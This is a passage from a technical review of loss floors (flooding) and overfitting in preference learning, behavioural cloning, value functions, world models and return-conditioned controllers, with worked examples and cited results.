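The method also outperformed DPO on larger models. With 40% of UltraFeedback's labels flipped, it raised the win rate from DPO's 56.1% to 68.5% for Llama-3.1-8B, and from 35.4% to 59.0% for Mistral-7B.

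The artificial flips were probably easier to detect than human mistakes, because they followed a fixed rule based on the pair's features and the method fitted a model of the same logistic form. Xu and colleagues did limit that model to the length features to make the task harder. On UltraFeedback, the method's accuracy was higher with 40% of labels flipped (70.8%) than with 10% (67.2%), perhaps because more flips made the rule easier to learn.

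With the original labels, flipping-aware DPO ranked pairs more accurately than DPO but produced no better answers (first column of results). This comparison doesn't test naturally ambiguous pairs, because Xu and colleagues removed pairs with a score difference of 0.5 or less from the test set, though the training set included close pairs. UltraFeedback's scores also come from AI feedback, not from people who might disagree.

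Ambiguous pairs are a problem for the theory too. Xu and colleagues prove that the flip model converges if the policy already predicts the true preferences and no pair is close to evenly split. When annotators are evenly divided, reversing their labels leaves the split at 50–50, so it's impossible to estimate from the data how often labels were flipped.

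## Learned controllers in unpredictable environments

A learned controller, such as a robot or a game-playing agent, chooses many actions in a row, and each action changes the situations it meets next, whereas a language model trained on preferences gives one answer to each prompt. The controller can have up to three trained parts: a policy that picks actions, a value function that estimates future reward, and a world model that predicts what will happen next. Each part fits different data, with its own source of randomness.

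| Part | What it fits | What is random | What a floor would act on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy trained by imitation | Demonstrated actions | Unsteady movements, varying habits and mistakes | Error or log-loss on the recorded actions |
| Value function | Estimates of future reward | Rewards, next states and later actions | Squared gap between estimate and target |
| World model | Next observations, often in compressed form | Events that the past does not determine | Loss on the predicted next state |

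No published study seems to have tested flooding, iFlood or AdaFlood on any of these parts, so the evidence comes from studies of how controllers overfit and from related thresholds that researchers already use.

### Imitating noisy demonstrations

Behavioural cloning trains a policy to reproduce recorded actions. Suppose the right steering command in some situation is 0.3, and the demonstrator's commands vary around it with a standard deviation of 0.1. A policy that always predicts 0.3 has an expected squared error of 0.1² = 0.01, the lowest possible.

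Many policies predict a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ instead of a single number. The loss on a recorded action a is then the negative logarithm of its probability density:

½ ln(2πσ²) + (a − μ)²/(2σ²)

With the right mean and σ = 0.1, the expected loss is ½ ln(2πe · 0.01) = −0.884, which is the irreducible loss. The right floor is therefore negative too. A floor of zero could leave the policy with a σ of about 0.39, nearly four times too wide. Flooding's formula works unchanged with a negative b, but the right value depends on the units. If the software records the same commands in hundredths of the original unit, the irreducible loss becomes 3.722. For a robot arm with seven equally noisy joints, the irreducible losses add up to −6.19 in the original units.

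This loss has no lower limit. If a flexible network memorises every recorded action, a − μ is zero on the training data and the loss is ln σ + 0.919, which keeps falling as σ shrinks. The mean squared difference between the memorised actions and new actions in the same situations is 0.02, because both contain noise.

| Predicted σ | Training loss | Expected loss on fresh actions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.165 | −0.884 | −0.516 |
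| 0.1 | −1.384 | −0.384 |
| 0.01 | −3.686 | 96.3 |
| 0.001 | −5.989 | 9,994 |

The first row shows a memorising policy held at the correct floor. Its loss on fresh actions is close to −0.537, the lowest that any σ can give with memorised means. The floor therefore prevents σ from collapsing, but the policy still reproduces the demonstrator's random movements. A fixed minimum for σ would also prevent the collapse without reversing any steps, and it would protect every prediction, not just the average.

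Real demonstrations also contain mistakes. *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (2025) points out that the standard cloning loss trains a robot to imitate people's errors along with their intended behaviour. A floor might keep a policy from copying isolated slips, but it can't identify demonstrators' habitual mistakes.

The loss function can also be wrong for the task. If half the drivers pass an obstacle on the left (−1) and half on the right (+1), the prediction with the lowest squared error is 0, which steers the car straight into the obstacle. The irreducible squared error is 1, and a loss floor at that level would not change the prediction.

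### When overfitting improves a policy

A training-loss floor could hold back a cloned policy that is still improving. In *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, Park and Levine (2026) built simulated robot tasks with scripted demonstrators that move much as people do, following narrow paths with smooth random variation and occasionally making mistakes and recovering. They trained policies with flow matching, a method that learns to turn random noise into a short sequence of actions.

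On two tasks, with 10,000 and 30,000 demonstrations, the validation loss kept rising while the robot's performance generally did not drop. The robot performed substantially worse at the step with the lowest validation loss than at the end of training. A floor set at the training loss from that earlier step would probably have kept performance near the lower level.

More data from the same source sometimes made the policies slightly worse. On one task, policies trained on 50,000 demonstrations did worse than policies trained on 10,000, on average across four independently drawn data sets of each size. The effect persisted in networks four times as large.

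Park and Levine consider whether the flow-matching loss is a poor measure of performance. The squared error of the generated actions tracked performance better, but performance kept rising after that error levelled off. They also suggest that an overfitted policy follows the nearest demonstration closely, which keeps it in situations the data cover. A policy that follows the demonstrations less closely may drift into unfamiliar situations, where its errors compound. The evidence for this explanation is indirect so far. The demonstrations also vary smoothly instead of containing independent noise at each step, so memorising them may do less harm than in the steering example.

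Cloning can still overfit badly when the data are few and poor. *Freeze, Don't Clone* (2026) studies policies that first learn from a large collection of demonstrations and then continue training on their own attempts, without the original data. If the cloning loss stays on, the policy quickly overfits to its poor early attempts and forgets the broader behaviour. It then explores a smaller area, so its value function lacks useful data. Switching off the cloning loss at the start of the second stage preserved wide exploration. A clipped floor would also switch the loss off, but only after the policy had fitted the poor attempts closely enough for the loss to reach the floor.

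These results suggest that the quality of the demonstrations matters more than the size of the gap between training and validation loss. Anyone testing a floor on a cloned policy should choose the floor's height by running the policy on the task.

### Value functions and their moving targets

A value function Q(s, a) estimates the total future reward after taking action a in state s. It usually discounts later rewards by a factor γ slightly below 1. Many methods train it on single transitions, each consisting of a state, an action, a reward r and the next state s′. They minimise the squared temporal-difference (TD) error:

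(r + γQ̄(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))²

Here a′ is the policy's next action, and Q̄ is the target network, a delayed copy of the value function. The target therefore depends partly on the value function's earlier estimates.

Suppose a controller can choose between a gamble that pays 10 with probability 0.1 and −2 otherwise, and a safe act that always pays 1. If the episode ends after either choice, the correct values are −0.8 and 1, with expected squared errors of 12.96 and zero. If the data contains equal numbers of each, the average irreducible error is 6.48. Using 6.48 as a shared per-example floor would push the estimate for the safe act about 2.5 away from 1, whereas ideal held-out floors would not change it.

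In longer tasks, the irreducible error changes as the policy learns. Suppose the next state is equally likely to be worth V or nothing, and γ is 0.99. The variance of the target is (0.99V/2)², which is about 0.98 when V is 2 and 98 when V is 20. A floor that was right when V was 2 would be a hundred times too low when V reached 20. If the policy instead learns to avoid the risky state, the error shrinks and the same floor becomes too high, so training would push correct estimates away from their targets. *Jitter* objects to constant floors even in ordinary supervised learning, and the objection is stronger here.

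#### Evidence that value functions overfit

*Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Deep Q-learning Algorithms* (2019) found that Q-learning tends to overfit and that this hurts performance, both in small problems where a table can hold every value and in larger ones. Sampling past transitions from a replay buffer reduced overfitting considerably, even though old transitions come from outdated policies.

Li, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Regulating Overfitting*, asked why agents often get worse when they take more training steps per new transition. They replayed a successful agent's recorded experience to new agents, which ruled out poor data collection as the only cause. They then shuffled the recording so that the data no longer shifted over time. Heavy training still hurt performance on their main test task, controlling a simulated swimming fish.

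They then tested which measurements could identify the best of four training intensities. Each figure is the average rank of the chosen agent, where 1 is the best and choosing at random would give 2.5:

| Measurement used to choose | Swimming fish | Seven tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Training TD error | 2.44 | 1.70 |
| Validation TD error | 1.36 | 1.61 |
| Bias relative to the true value | 2.22 | 1.70 |
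| Extra value given to the policy's own actions | 2.28 | 1.82 |

Validation TD error was by far the best guide on the swimming task, which Li and colleagues chose because heavy training did the most damage there. Across seven tasks, it beat training TD error and bias by only 0.1 of a rank, not much more than the statistical uncertainty. A training-loss floor would act on training TD error, which was barely better than chance on the swimming task.

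Several ordinary regularisers, including dropout, weight decay and periodic network resets, lowered validation TD error and improved performance, but none worked on every task. Li and colleagues therefore trained several agents with different regularisers on a shared replay buffer and let the agent with the lowest validation TD error act. This often matched or beat the best single regulariser.

They caution that the moving objective makes it hard to measure overfitting precisely. *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL* (2025) argues that a rising validation TD error can have a cause other than ordinary overfitting. In its experiments, larger networks had lower TD errors on both training and validation data, whereas memorising noise would normally widen the gap between the two. It attributes the rise to updates of the target network, which also change the targets on transitions that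 the value function hasn't trained on, so fitting the training targets more accurately can raise the validation error. It recommends smaller batches or larger networks, and nothing in its explanation suggests that reversing the gradient would help.

A relative measure might work better than a fixed floor when targets keep changing. *A Case for Validation Buffer in Pessimistic Actor-Critic* (2024) divides the TD error on unseen transitions by the TD error on training transitions. A ratio near 1 indicates little overfitting, whatever the current size of the rewards. The method requires extra experience. It collected 5,000 validation transitions for every 10,000 used in training.

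A policy that picks the action with the highest estimate tends to pick one whose estimate is too high, and noise isn't the only cause. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) shows that a function flexible enough to pass through every sample can overestimate badly between the samples, even when the samples are exact. The irreducible loss on exact samples is zero, so a floor would add error at those samples when there is no noise to protect against.

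### Thresholds that controllers already use

Three common techniques limit how far a controller's loss or confidence can go:

| Technique | What it limits | What happens at the limit | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free bits | Divergence between predicted and observed representations | The gradient becomes zero | Keep information in the representation |
| Uniform mixing | Every predicted probability | The formula makes more extreme values impossible | Avoid infinite losses |
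| Entropy target | Average randomness of the policy's actions | The weight on randomness changes gradually | Keep the controller exploring |

None of them is flooding, because none reverses the gradient of a training loss once it is low.

#### Free bits

Free bits began as a fix for networks that compress data into hidden variables. Training penalises the KL divergence between the distribution of these variables for a given input and a default distribution. The easiest way to reduce the penalty is to make the variables independent of the input. *Improving Variational Inference with Inverse Autoregressive Flow* (2016) replaces the penalty for each group of variables with max(λ, KL), so the network can't reduce it further by using less than λ nats of information. In tests on CIFAR-10 with λ from 0 to 8, values from 0.125 to 2 improved the fit.

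Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, use the same idea in Dreamer, a controller that learns by imagining the results of its actions. An encoder turns each observation into a compact representation, while a predictor estimates that representation from the past alone. Two losses penalize the KL divergence between the encoder's output and the predictor's estimate. One trains the predictor, and the other, with a tenth of the weight, makes the representation easier to predict. Both have the form max(1, KL), so they stop contributing to learning when the divergence is below 1 nat. Training then concentrates on reconstructing the observation and predicting the reward and whether the episode continues.

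The threshold also limits memorisation, much as a clipped per-example floor of 1 would. If the encoder assigns all its probability to one representation, the divergence is −ln p, where p is the probability the predictor gave to that representation. The gradient disappears once p exceeds 0.368. For a coin flip, the best prediction already has a divergence of 0.693, so memorising the recorded result doesn't lower the loss. With eight equally likely outcomes, the best prediction has a divergence of 2.08, and the predictor can still lower its loss by memorising until p rises from 0.125 to 0.368. However, the divergence loss also provides no gradient for learning a perfectly predictable detail worth less than 1 nat if the rest of the prediction is accurate.

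The published ablations don't isolate the effect of this threshold. The preprint *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) reports removing Dreamer's robustness techniques one at a time on 14 tasks. Every technique helped on average, and the divergence objective mattered most. But the preprint treats free bits and KL balancing as one technique. KL balancing trains the predictor towards the representation more strongly than the representation towards the predictor. In the previous version of Dreamer, *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020), balancing alone improved results on 44 tasks, worsened them on 6 and made no difference on 5. Much of the later benefit could therefore have come from balancing.

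Free bits has critics outside control research. *A Batch Normalized Inference Network Keeps the KL Vanishing Away* (2020) repeats an earlier objection that the sudden change of slope at the threshold makes optimisation harder, and reports better results with its own method for keeping the KL divergence above zero.

#### Uniform mixing

Dreamer also replaces each predicted distribution over discrete values with a mixture of 99% network output and 1% uniform distribution. In the standard model with 200 million parameters, each hidden variable has 64 possible values, so the probability of any value stays between about 0.00016 and 0.990, and its log-loss stays between 0.010 and 8.76 nats. Hafner and colleagues introduced the mixture after seeing occasional spikes in the divergence losses. The policy uses it too, so every available discrete action keeps at least a small probability.

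This floor is very low. In the earlier example with 80% positive labels, a model with 1% mixing could still give each memorised label a probability of 0.995. Its expected loss on fresh labels would then be 1.70 nats, more than three times the irreducible 0.500. Mixing prevents infinite losses but still allows severe overconfidence. The preprint's ablation summary includes no separate result for mixing.

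#### Entropy targets

Soft actor-critic is a widely used method for continuous actions such as joint movements. It rewards the policy for its entropy as well as for success, with a weight α known as the temperature. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018) lets the user set a minimum average entropy H̄ instead of tuning α by hand. A textbook treatment, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), writes the loss that adjusts α as the average of

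−α(ln π(a|s) + H̄)

over sampled states and actions, where π(a|s) is the policy's probability density for action a in state s. As *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithm with Truly-satisfied Inequality Constraint* (2023) explains, α rises when entropy is below the target and falls when it is above.

Entropy is the policy's expected log-loss on its own actions, so the entropy target resembles a floor on an average loss and has the same weakness. *Regularization of Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms with Automatic Temperature Adjustment* (2023) averages the constraint over the states at each time step, so a policy can meet it by acting randomly in some states and almost deterministically in others. Because the actions come from the policy itself instead of recorded data, the target doesn't show whether the policy has memorised a demonstration.

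The target is usually negative, for the same reason as in the steering example, and is often set to minus the number of action dimensions. *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Adaptive Control Parameters for AUV Stabilization under Current Disturbance* (2023) uses −18 for an underwater vehicle's controller with 18 outputs. If the outputs were independent and normally distributed, each could have a standard deviation of about 0.089.

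A fixed target doesn't suit every environment. Hafner and colleagues say it slows a controller's exploration when rewards are rare and lowers its final performance when rewards are frequent. They found no settings that were stable across all their tasks, though they give no figures for this. *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2026) lowers the target during training so that the policy gradually becomes less random. A floor on a controller's training loss would probably need a schedule too.

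### A gamble that no floor repairs

Some controllers, such as the Decision Transformer, use a return-conditioned policy instead of a value function. The policy learns to predict each recorded action from the state and the total reward that followed. The user then specifies a high return, and the policy picks the actions that preceded such returns in the data.

Suppose the data contain many choices between the earlier gamble, which returns 10 with probability 0.1 and −2 otherwise, and a safe act that returns 1. Every episode with a return of 10 contains the gamble, so a policy conditioned on a return of 10 learns to gamble. More data, even an unlimited amount, only moves its probability of gambling closer to 1, although gambling returns −0.8 on average.

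The prediction is correct, because the action was the gamble in every such episode. The irreducible loss at that return is zero, so there is no noise for a floor to stop the model from fitting. A shared per-example floor of 0.1 would lower the probability of gambling to 0.905 and improve the average reward only to −0.63. The floor would have to exceed 0.693 to make the safe act more likely than the gamble, and a floor that high would also disrupt the correct response to a request for a return of 1. A held-out floor would be zero, since any other model trained on the data would make the same prediction.

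*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) shows that asking a policy for a lower return doesn't always help. In its example, one action always returns 1, while another sometimes returns 1 but averages −2.5. A policy asked for a return of 1 chooses the second action a third of the time, so its average return is −0.17.

They prove that, with unlimited data, such a policy reliably achieves a goal only if knowing that the goal was reached doesn't change the probabilities of the chance events involved. A return of 10 fails this test, because the chance of winning the gamble is 10% beforehand but 100% among episodes that ended with a return of 10.

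The proposed remedy, ESPER, sorts episodes into groups that depend on what the controller did and not on how the environment responded. It trains the grouping against a model that tries to predict the next state, and penalises groups that help it do so. It then labels each episode with its group's average return and trains the policy on those labels. In the simple example, the gamble is labelled −0.8 and the safe act 1, so a request for a return of 1 produces the safe act.

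Paster and colleagues compared the best performance of each method over three runs. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) is a method that learns a cautious value function. The highest possible expected score is 1 on every task:

| Task | Return-conditioned | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four, partly random opponent | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048, a sliding-tile puzzle | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

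The Connect Four result is uncertain because the paper's text says the return-conditioned policy could not average more than 0.2. In a separate test, training the return-conditioned policy on all 5 million frames instead of 5% of them did not improve it. ESPER needs a reasonably accurate model of the environment, and its adversarial training can be sensitive to settings.

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues reached a similar conclusion at about the same time in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (2022). Their guarantees require an almost deterministic environment and enough episodes with the requested return. They also give an example in which no target return produces the best policy. Action A succeeds 90% of the time but appears in only 10% of the data, while action B succeeds 10% of the time and makes up the rest. Each accounts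 for half of all successes, so a policy conditioned on success picks A only half the time and succeeds in 50% of attempts, compared with 90% if it always picked A.

That policy is still far better than the one that produced the data, which succeeded 18% of the time. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proves that exactly imitating the actions from successful episodes can't reduce the success rate, and that the relative improvement depends on how much success varies between actions. When two actions succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, one round of imitation raises the success rate only from 50% to 50.005%.

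The guarantee requires a measure of success that matches the real objective. Russo shows how to build one by rescaling returns to lie between 0 and 1 and marking each episode as a success with probability equal to its rescaled return. In the gamble, a return of 10 becomes 1, the safe payment of 1 becomes 0.25 and a loss of 2 becomes 0. The gamble then succeeds 10% of the time and the safe act 25%. If the controller starts by choosing each equally often, imitating the successes raises the share of safe acts to 71% and the average reward from 0.10 to 0.49. Repeating the process with new data raises the average reward further.

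Counting only returns above a high threshold as successes breaks this match. In Russo's example with 100 actions, moderately high thresholds sped up improvement, but very high ones favoured volatile actions with poor average returns and made the policy worse. *Dichotomy of Control* (2022) keeps a form of return conditioning but limits it to what the controller's actions can influence. This method outperformed ordinary return conditioning in highly random environments, but it still can't combine the good parts of several mediocre episodes. All these remedies change what the policy learns to predict, which a loss floor does not do.

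### The closest test of flooding, and a direct one

The closest published experiment with a changing task comes from image generation. In a generative adversarial network, a generator produces images while a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones, so each network's task changes as the other improves. *Flooding Regularization for Stable Training of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2023) puts a floor under the discriminator's loss. Across several loss functions, the best version applied a floor of intermediate value to each example's loss before averaging.

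This is encouraging for moving targets in general, but a floor is easier to set for an image generator than for a value function. With the standard loss, the generator's loss at the ideal end point is ln 2 in theory, whatever the images show. A value function has no such fixed reference, because its irreducible error depends on the rewards, the environment and the current policy.

Researchers could test floors directly on imitation learning with Park and Levine's simulated tasks, which let them set how often the demonstrator makes mistakes. The software can generate up to 200,000 steps per second, so one set of policies could train only on fresh demonstrations, which they would have no chance to memorise. The others would reuse a fixed data set with flooding, held-out floors, early stopping or no restraint. If a floor helps by preventing memorisation, it should close part of the gap in task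 performance between the unrestrained policies and those trained on fresh data, and a larger part as mistakes become more common.

Researchers could use Li and colleagues' shared replay buffer to compare a loss floor for value functions fairly with dropout, weight decay and resets. One version of the floor could be a fraction of the recent validation TD error, updated as the targets change, and another could be constant. The test should include both nearly deterministic tasks and tasks with random rewards, because a floor that helps equally in both is probably doing something other than preventing the value function from fitting noise.
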